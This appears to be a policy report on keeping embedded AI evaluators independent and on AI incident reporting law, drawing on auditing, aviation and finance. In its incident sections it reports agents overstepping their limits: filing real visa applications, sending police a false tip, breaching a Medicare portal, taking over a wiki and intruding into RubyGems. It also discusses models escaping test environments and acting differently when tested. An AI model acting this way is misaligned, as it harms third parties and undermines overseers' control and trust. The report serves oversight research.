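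METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors, because it includes two findings that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff (METR, 2026). In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

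But the November finding is less awkward for Anthropic than it looks, because a report of rapid acceleration supports its chief executive, who was already arguing that AI was advancing too fast and that governments should act. The May finding is more persuasive because a poorly argued risk report helps nobody at Anthropic.

Neither finding rules out cultural capture. METR and Anthropic's safety staff worry about the same dangers, and an evaluator who shares a developer's assumptions can criticize its arguments but still miss the same problems. Nobody has yet repeated one of METR's placements with a different team, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors' readings. That would be the most direct way to find out whether METR's closeness to the developer affects what it finds.

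### Do large developers want rules that burden rivals?

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his argument that companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to win strict rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and modify. Stigler similarly argued that established firms in other industries use regulation to keep out competitors.

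Amodei had answered Sacks in October 2025, saying that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller companies from California's AI safety law. That support is hard to explain if the aim was to burden newcomers, but the exemption would not help a large rival such as Meta. Meta, which employed LeCun and released open models at the time, also had an interest in the question.

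Embedded evaluation could become a barrier to entry even if nobody intends it to. Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on building capacity with Accenture, and a law that required every developer to match this would exclude most small ones. Scaling the requirement to a model's capabilities would avoid this problem. Whether a developer supports scaling would be better evidence of its motives than its warnings about danger are.

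### How much of the capture test the record can meet

Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation, and METR and Accenture are not regulators. The test can still apply if governments come to rely on these evaluators instead of their own inspectors, which is roughly how Boeing's employees came to certify parts of the 737 MAX.

In the public interest, people outside a developer should be able to find out whether its safeguards work before a failure harms them. McCandlish, who defends the redactions, disputes part of this because he thinks publishing some of the evidence would itself make AI more dangerous.

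A shift away from the public interest is harder to show. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish in October 2025, and a year later Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's reports, so publication terms have moved toward the public interest. OpenAI's November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, but they give outsiders more than they had before September. A broken promise is a reason for distrust, but it would count as a shift in regulation only if governments had held off on making rules because of the promise, and so far nobody has shown that they did.

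The industry's own actions are unusually well documented. Developers openly say that they chose the evaluators, set the scope of their work and decided what to redact. Their intent is uncertain. Anthropic may have made its redactions to protect the public from a faster AI race, to protect itself from competitors, or both.

Showing the evidence to someone who does not build AI models could reveal more. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that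 this justified not publishing the report, but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Sharing it would carry some risk of a leak, but if Anthropic refuses again, the danger of helping competitors will explain that refusal less well than it explained the redactions in the public version.

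## Safeguards for the independence of AI evaluators

METR's agreement with Anthropic determined how much of METR's November findings the public could read. Two documents from September 2026 propose terms for future agreements. One is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that more than 100 people signed on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The Forum, a group of twelve organizations, wants each developer to host several evaluators that are independent, open about their methods, safe from retaliation, and able to see what the developer's own senior risk staff see. In the other, Charnock and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend much the same, plus continuous placements, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for urgent warnings.

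Most of the evidence on whether such safeguards work comes from other industries.

### Who selects the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, as Gujarat's plants could before the reforms there. The Forum's conditions limit which evaluators are eligible but still let the developer pick from those that qualify.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may hope to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, cannot deal with this incentive. A fixed term would weaken this incentive. If a developer appoints an evaluator for three years and can dismiss it only for a security breach, the evaluator can write a harsh report in the first year without losing access before the term ends.

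Auditing offers another partial remedy. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor of a company listed in the United States, so executives cannot choose who checks their accounts. Independent directors of an AI developer could choose its evaluators in the same way. This would prevent executives from replacing an evaluator who had embarrassed them, though directors also have reasons to protect the company.

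Having a government agency or a lottery assign evaluators would do more to prevent developers from shopping for lenient ones. But the agency would need staff who can tell which evaluators are competent, and the developer would have to open its most sensitive systems to people it did not choose. The developer could reasonably keep the right to reject an evaluator on security grounds if it had to justify each rejection to the agency.

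### Who pays

Many evaluators are small, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that an evaluator could come to rely on a single developer's contracts. The Forum would ban payments that depend on what the evaluator finds. A flat fee satisfies that rule, but the developer can still decline to renew the contract after an unflattering report. The Forum therefore also wants evaluators to have funding they can count on after such a report, but it does not specify the source.

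Donations avoid direct dependence on the developer but can create an indirect link. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. He does not document any altered findings, and it is unclear what findings such a donor would favor. Someone with shares in one developer may want favorable reports about it and critical ones about its rivals, while someone who gives out of fear of AI may prefer alarming reports about all of them. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. Having several funders would reduce any one donor's influence, but it would not help much if they had all invested in the same company.

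Public money removes both problems, but governments have provided little of it. The American institute's 2024 budget was at most a twentieth of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on its partnership with Accenture. A publicly funded evaluator also depends on politicians, who can cut its budget or replace its head.

A pooled levy would charge every developer by a formula, so that none could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from those banks. Gujarat's central pool did not test a levy, because the researchers had raised the money themselves. A levy prevents one company from buying leniency, but the companies together may still press for a smaller budget.

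### A standards body that developers would fund

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the most ambitious proposal for shared industry funding. It calls for an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

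Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

Hassabis favors industry funding because the body would need top technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Kellerman's *AI* quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who argues that self-regulation has the best chance of producing a capable team without years of waiting. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September,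 however, the White House accord relied on voluntary steps by the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) interpreted this as a signal that no government regulation was coming for now.

Industry has sometimes funded useful inspection. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that grew into TÜV, which now certifies products ranging from cars to medical devices. Factory owners benefit from strict boiler inspection because an explosion also wrecks their own property. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes, so it has less to gain from a strict inspector.

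FINRA's record offers weak support for the model. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* reports that member firms paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, about 59 percent of its operating revenue. The essay also cites law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only eighteen investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. A low number of sanctions proves little by itself, and the SEC may have handled the serious cases.

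The consulting firm SLCG compared FINRA's decisions with public records, which is a better test. Kahn reports that in the first year FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted," it labeled none, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it is not neutral, but others could check its list.

FINRA also has the advantage that most American brokerages must belong to it, while membership in Hassabis's body would initially be voluntary. If six developers split a $300 million budget equally, one that disliked its results could leave and withdraw $50 million in funding. The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks had the same weakness. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told the press that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory.

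The design of the tests gives developers a second source of influence. Hassabis proposes that the body develop its first tests in consultation with them and build its own secret tests later. Tech Trenches calls for public funding and for secret tests from the first day. The essay also warns that large developers could let the threshold for a "frontier" model become outdated, so that it catches smaller rivals. By its figures, if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that costs $900 million to train today would cost about $33 million in three years. Hassabis wants regular updates to the threshold, which would prevent this if someone other than the large developers decides on them.

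Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that can block a release from the start, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). His model is the FAA, which shows that an agency with such powers can still defer to the firms it oversees. Industry funding therefore seems less dangerous than industry control over the budget, the tests or the decision to take part. A body funded by a compulsory levy set by law would be much safer than one that depends on its members' goodwill.

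### Limits on other business

An evaluator may hold back a damaging finding to protect a larger contract. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The Forum wants a similar rule barring evaluators from other significant commercial business with frontier developers.

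The word "significant" needs a definition. If the limit were 5 percent of revenue, a consulting firm with $70 billion in revenue could do $3.5 billion of other business with the developer it evaluates. A limit in dollars, or a flat ban, would be harder to get around. But either would exclude large firms with the staff and money to work at several developers, leaving more of the work to small nonprofits.

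### Disclosure of conflicts

Disclosing a conflict of interest is inexpensive and lets readers decide how much to trust a report, although it does not remove the conflict. Registered audit firms in the United States must describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, both before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to be especially important in AI.

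A disclosure rule works only if it covers the relationships that could bias an evaluator. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluator currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator who left the developer last month, or has an offer to join it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

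Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR. A recent OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the previous job. A member of the team that studied Anthropic's research speed was discussing a job with Anthropic during the study. Bak-Coleman found the second case in METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have been more open than the checklist required. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding. But Australian nursing-home inspectors who hoped for an industry job tended to be more sympathetic to the industry, so a checklist should cover discussions about future jobs.

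Another gap concerns evaluators in which a developer's competitor has invested. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not bar the work on that ground alone. The worry is that Goodfire might treat OpenAI too harshly or leak its secrets, rather than that OpenAI might capture Goodfire.

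### Rotation

Rotation limits the time an evaluator has to grow close to a developer's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant and normally moves each one after no more than seven years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to step aside after five years, although the audit firm may stay.

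Florida's restaurant inspections suggest that an inspector new to a restaurant finds more problems. But bank supervision suggests that local knowledge matters when the work requires judgment, and the FAA's auditors found that frequent turnover made inspectors easier to mislead. Evaluating a developer's safeguards is probably more like assessing a bank's loans than inspecting a restaurant.

Rotation also requires spare evaluators. Suppose six developers each need one team to check whether their models might secretly work against them, and only eight teams in the world can do this. (The Forum has twelve members, but not all of them do this kind of work.) Suppose also that a new team takes three months to learn a developer's systems, and that developers, to protect their secrets, make a departing team wait six months before it moves to a competitor.

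Under a two-year limit, each placement occupies a team for 30 months, including 24 months at the developer and six months of waiting. Covering all six developers at all times therefore requires 6 × 30/24, or 7.5, teams.

| Longest stay | Teams needed for six developers | Share of the stay spent learning the systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.5 | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 6.6 | 5% |
| 7 years | 6.4 | 3.6% |

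Eight teams are barely enough to follow the two-year rule with six developers. A seventh developer would make the rule impossible to follow, because it would raise the requirement to 8.75 teams. Conflicts of interest also reduce the choice of teams. If past jobs or investors rule each team out of two of the six developers, a developer that has to replace its team has only about four others to choose from, most of them already busy elsewhere.

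One solution is to follow the auditing rule, which rotates people but lets the organization stay. An evaluator with six staff at a developer could replace three of them every year, so that nobody stays longer than two years and half the team always knows the systems. The evaluator would still need three new qualified people a year for each developer. Rotation also wouldn't reduce the organization's own wish to keep its access, which has to be addressed through how evaluators are selected and funded.

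### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes leniency less valuable to an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire her. Under US banking law, a senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank must wait one year after leaving the regulator before working for that bank.

A one-year wait before an evaluator can join a developer may be too short. Suppose a job at the developer pays $500,000 a year more than she earns now and she expects to keep it for four years, making it worth $2 million to her. If the offer will still stand after the wait, the delay reduces that value by only about $95,000 at a 5 percent discount rate. If there is a one-in-three chance that the offer will lapse, the value falls to about $1.3 million. Skills and hiring plans change quickly in AI, so a one-year wait might deter evaluators more than it deters bank examiners.

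A waiting period before evaluators can join a developer they assessed may deter people from becoming evaluators, especially if the rule is broad. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could also cover the developer's competitors, which would shut a departing evaluator out of most of the companies that want her skills. Covering competitors helps protect trade secrets, but covering the developer she assessed matters more for discouraging leniency. An evaluator's employer could make a narrow ban easier to accept by paying her during the wait.

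Under auditing law, if a company hires a member of its audit team as a top financial executive, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company for a year, so the company must find another auditor. Copying this rule could backfire in AI. A developer that disliked a strict evaluator could disqualify it by hiring one of the evaluator's staff, unless the law required the developer to find an equally qualified replacement.

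### Too few people without ties

All these rules would be easier to apply if more people could do evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone who has had ties to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable because the pool of experts is so small. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced Collin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months.

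The nursing-home study gives some reason to accept evaluators who used to work in industry, but the inspectors it studied probably did not own shares in the homes they visited. Former AI employees often do own shares in their old company, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell them for some time. If an evaluator holds $3 million of a developer's stock and a damaging report would lower the price by 2 percent, reporting honestly would cost her $60,000. She should not work on reports about that developer until she can sell.

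Two American heart associations use a more flexible rule when they write medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could let staff who used to work for a developer explain that developer's systems, while colleagues without ties write the conclusions. The evaluator would keep the former employees' expertise, but their explanations can still influence their colleagues' views of the systems.

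*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests giving less weight to testing by people with conflicts of interest instead of excluding them. It measures how thoroughly experts have tested a model by multiplying each tester's hours by scores for independence and access, both at most 1, and adding up the results. For example, 1,000 hours by an independent tester with full access count as 1,000. The same hours count as 300 for an in-house tester with full access and an independence score of 0.3, and as 200 for an independent tester who can only send the model questions and so has an access score of 0.2.

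The formula shows that independence is worth little without access. But it also treats 10,000 hours of testing with an independence score of 0.1 as equal to 1,000 fully independent hours. The two are not equivalent if the tester avoids looking for problems, because more hours can make up only for problems missed by accident.

*why ai evaluation regimes are bad* rejects this approach altogether, arguing that evaluators are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. The concern about the burden of proof is a good reason not to treat an evaluation as permission to release a model. But if developers had to prove that their models were safe, someone would still have to judge the proof, and that person would come from the same small pool of evaluators.

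### Review by colleagues who are not embedded

When there are too few teams to rotate, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator's other staff periodically review the embedded team's findings. This addresses cultural capture because the reviewers have not spent months among the developer's employees. It also requires far fewer people than a second team.

After the Southwest scandal, FAA office managers had to sign off on every disclosure, often with little evidence in the file. Reviewers of AI evaluations could easily end up in the same position if they saw only the embedded team's summary. They would need the underlying evidence, which the developer may not want to share with more people. Evaluators who have rotated out of the same developer would make good reviewers, since they already know its systems and have probably seen some of its confidential information.

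Colleagues still share an employer and often agree on which dangers matter. The Forum therefore wants developers to host several organizations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. This costs more but gives outsiders better evidence. If two organizations examine the same monitoring system and only one finds a serious flaw, readers will know to ask why their findings differ.

### Editorial control and limits on redaction

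If a developer can edit a report, it can hide what an honest evaluator found. Both September documents propose that the evaluator control the final text and that the developer be allowed to remove only certain kinds of information. The Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, and it calls for a deadline for the redaction process. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer should not be able to remove a finding because it is unfavorable, and that the evaluator should state whether each redaction matters to its conclusions.

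Some details, such as ways to evade a monitor, should not be published. Intellectual property is the hardest category to limit and could still cover much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report. A reader with no stake in the company could check whether each redaction fits the list. The evaluator could also publish a range or a rough comparison instead of an exact figure. For instance, from "monitors missed between a quarter and a half of the test attacks," readers would learn that the safeguard is weak without learning which attacks worked.

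Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the evaluator could still disclose that the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part. But companies would use it mainly when the results were bad, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. Charnock and colleagues recommend against letting developers block publication.

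### Escalation to a board or government

Publication is too slow if an evaluator discovers an urgent danger, and the employee who receives the warning may be responsible for the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose a three-step process for reporting concerns. The evaluator would first report to a named senior employee in charge of safety. If the concern is serious or remains unresolved, it would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The gravest cases would go to a government agency when the company has failed to act. The Forum similarly asks for prompt and unfiltered contact with boards.

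The Southwest case, which became public only after two inspectors went to Congress, supports giving evaluators a way to report problems outside the chain of command. American auditors already have one. An auditor who finds that management has not dealt with a serious illegal act must report it to the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC, and if it does not, the auditor must. Having no choice makes it less awkward for the auditor to report a client.

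The auditing rule relies on a clear standard for what to report and a regulator with enforcement power, and AI evaluators lack both. Auditors can compare a company's conduct with the law, whereas Charnock and colleagues do not specify which findings would be serious enough to escalate. The SEC can punish a company, but CAISI cannot stop a release. A developer and its evaluator could agree in advance on some triggers for escalation, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment or a monitoring failure lasting more than a week.

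The threat of a report to government may make developers less willing to admit evaluators, so Charnock and colleagues expect this step to be difficult while placements remain voluntary. In the meantime, they want individual evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. Protection from employers matters because an evaluation organization that fears losing access may also want its staff to keep quiet.

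## Safeguards in AI incident reporting and law

Even an evaluator working inside an AI developer sees only a small part of what the developer's agents do, so outsiders usually learn of a failure only when the developer reports it or a victim notices it. In several cases from 2026, this took months.

### What developers have disclosed

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. In July, an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

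Australia's government also learned of an incident late. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable." Australian rules may have given OpenAI little reason to report the breach quickly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 45 relevant provisions in Australia's AI rules and guidance, of which only two concern the reporting of serious incidents.

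On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, along with six cases. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. According to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express, the framework has researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a full list or a measure of how often its models misbehave.

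OpenAI's earlier decisions are a reason to involve someone else in deciding what to disclose. That spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

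OpenAI is working on a formal way to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, and on September 9 it asked Congress for binding incident-reporting rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

### What the law makes them report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out, the term covers four kinds of event:

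- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk.

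New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice completed in July 2025 explains how they can comply. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

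SB 53's deception clause is the only trigger in either law that clearly doesn't require confirmed harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The visa applications and the false tip would probably not have qualified under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and neither seems to have raised the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the information is in near misses like these. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a health care estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

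Federal officials have started to fill this gap, though not yet by law. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that reporting incidents was a national security obligation. Its statement named no penalty for failing to comply, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). A week later, three federal agencies published incident practices that cover near misses and cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. These practices are voluntary, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and has until about February 1,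 2027, to send the president recommendations.

### A receiver that does not punish

At Southwest Airlines, one FAA supervisor received the airline's disclosure, judged it and was responsible for enforcing the rule the airline had broken. Several proposals for AI would separate these jobs. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and found that one system can rarely be used both to learn from failures and to hold companies accountable. People report more freely to a body that cannot fine them, as pilots do to NASA. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could embarrass them.

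*Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and create independent investigation authorities, as in aviation. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also recommends an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents.

The federal government has so far kept reporting and enforcement close together. The Justice Department's AI task force, which organizes the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, is also its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors won't necessarily read every report, but a company's lawyers will assume that they might. Mehta's proposed clearinghouse has a milder form of the same problem because he suggests sending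 reports first to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. However, he would have groups independent of the reporting company decide how to respond, with recusal rules for members who work for developers.

A reporting scheme can fail even when a neutral body receives the reports. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. They expect AI developers to be reluctant too, because competitors could learn from the reports. They also warn that copying the FAA's close relationship with airlines could lead to regulatory capture.

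A body that receives incident reports but has no enforcement powers cannot make a company fix anything. An AI scheme therefore probably needs both a confidential channel for employees, run by a body that cannot punish, and compulsory company reports to a regulator with enforcement powers.

### Protecting employees without excusing companies

A law can require people to report incidents and still protect those who do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests an approach for AI similar to the EU's aviation regulation, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, treats reporters non-punitively, and removes identifying details.

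*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes offering liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits to companies that disclose near misses. This has little downside for near misses, because there are no victims to compensate. Extending the liability protection to harmful incidents would be much worse, because the company would gain at its victims' expense. For those incidents, a regulator can instead waive its own fine for a prompt report and leave victims free to sue.

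Reports will be harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an account of a particular training run may identify both the company and the employee who reported it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narratives with categories broad enough that each covers several reports. But another developer could not learn what to fix from a category such as "agent exceeded its permissions". The organization that receives the reports could keep the full account and publish only the category.

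The FAA's disclosure program excludes reckless and intentional violations. A similar program for AI would need to apply that exclusion to the company's conduct rather than the agent's. Suppose a manager switches off a monitor to finish a training run sooner, and an agent then escapes. Nobody told the agent to escape, but the manager switched off the monitor deliberately, so the company should not be able to avoid a penalty by reporting the incident.

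Incident reporting also needs a rule for repeated failures. One reason OpenAI gave for not disclosing the wiki episode was that it resembled earlier behavior. The FAA gives extra scrutiny to a violation with the same root cause as an earlier one, because the first fix may have failed. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether repeats of one AI failure count as one incident or many. Counting each repeat and grouping them by root cause would make failed fixes easier to see.

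### Deadlines and proof of the fix

The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but a reporting deadline alone might not have prevented it. Anthropic probably told them within 15 days of noticing the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed it, so a deadline that starts at detection needs to come with a duty to look for incidents. The federal practices recommend tamper-resistant logs, and a binding rule could require developers to search them regularly. Automated searches will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

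Short deadlines can also produce thin reports, because a company may need weeks to work out what happened. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, in which the company files a brief early notice and amends it later.

The notice should lead to a tested fix. In the FAA's disclosure program, auditors found many files with no good evidence that the fix had worked. The federal AI practices call for a root-cause analysis, an after-action report and stronger controls before a system resumes operation, but they don't require anyone outside the company to check the fix.

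Unlike airlines, AI developers can repeat an incident many times to test a fix. Suppose an agent left its test environment in 20 of 1,000 runs. If the fix changed nothing, 100 new runs would still have about a 13 percent chance of showing no escapes. Bringing that chance below 5 percent would take about 150 runs. But Mehta cites evidence that some models recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently, so the regulator should also check logs from ordinary use.

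### Public totals and continued inspection

The public needs a way to see whether a confidential scheme works. The criteria for assessing AI governance in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether official bodies have published records of the specific incidents they received or handled, and whether reporting covers near misses. An article in Independent Australia argues that a public register should show who noticed a problem, who acted and whether the fix worked, without exposing personal data.

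Raw incident totals would be misleading, as they are in aviation. If one developer reports 40 incidents in ten million agent tasks and another reports ten in one million, the first has more incidents but less than half the rate. Even the rate may mostly reflect how hard each company looks for incidents. Regulators could make the totals more useful by adding how long each company took to detect its incidents and how many of its promised fixes are overdue.

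Regulators have to keep inspecting companies whatever those companies disclose, because companies will report their own problems only if staying silent is risky. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government is not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests having independent auditors report to corporate boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance.

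For now, the companies largely check themselves. Under the White House accord, they have agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee overseeing the checks should meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding," so a company is still free to ignore it.

### Laws that would back cooperation with force

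Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the accord because its audits are compulsory. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety-framework rules. But developers hire their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there. And because the audit checks compliance with those rules, a developer could pass even if its published plan for managing catastrophic risk was weak.

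Congress had three major proposals before it on December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. A fourth proposal, which Anthropic had circulated privately, leaked in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

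| Law or proposal | Who inspects | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | The audit itself blocks nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations set up under the new regulator | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Evaluations set up under the new regulator | Any advanced model it has not approved for release |
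| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Dangerous models, and capability growth above a limit it sets |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no license | A model that it persuades a court poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, since its embedded evaluators would work for the government. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the owners of websites that agents break into. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

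Licensing matters more when evaluators are private, because a regulator can revoke a lenient evaluator's license. Anthropic's draft would not give the regulator that threat. But a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so the licensing body would also have to recheck some of the evaluators' work. In September, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which created the state's own framework for third-party evaluation and audits.

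None of the federal proposals is likely to pass in its present form. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the party has not settled how to handle AI, and the president opposes broad regulation of it.

### Whistleblowers and outside groups

A government evaluator will still miss things that employees know. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists whistleblower protections alongside incident reporting and independent assessment. The usefulness of these protections would depend on details such as which disclosures they cover. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute over contact with an outside organization, which suggests one gap. A law that protects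 only reports to government might not cover a conversation with an evaluator.

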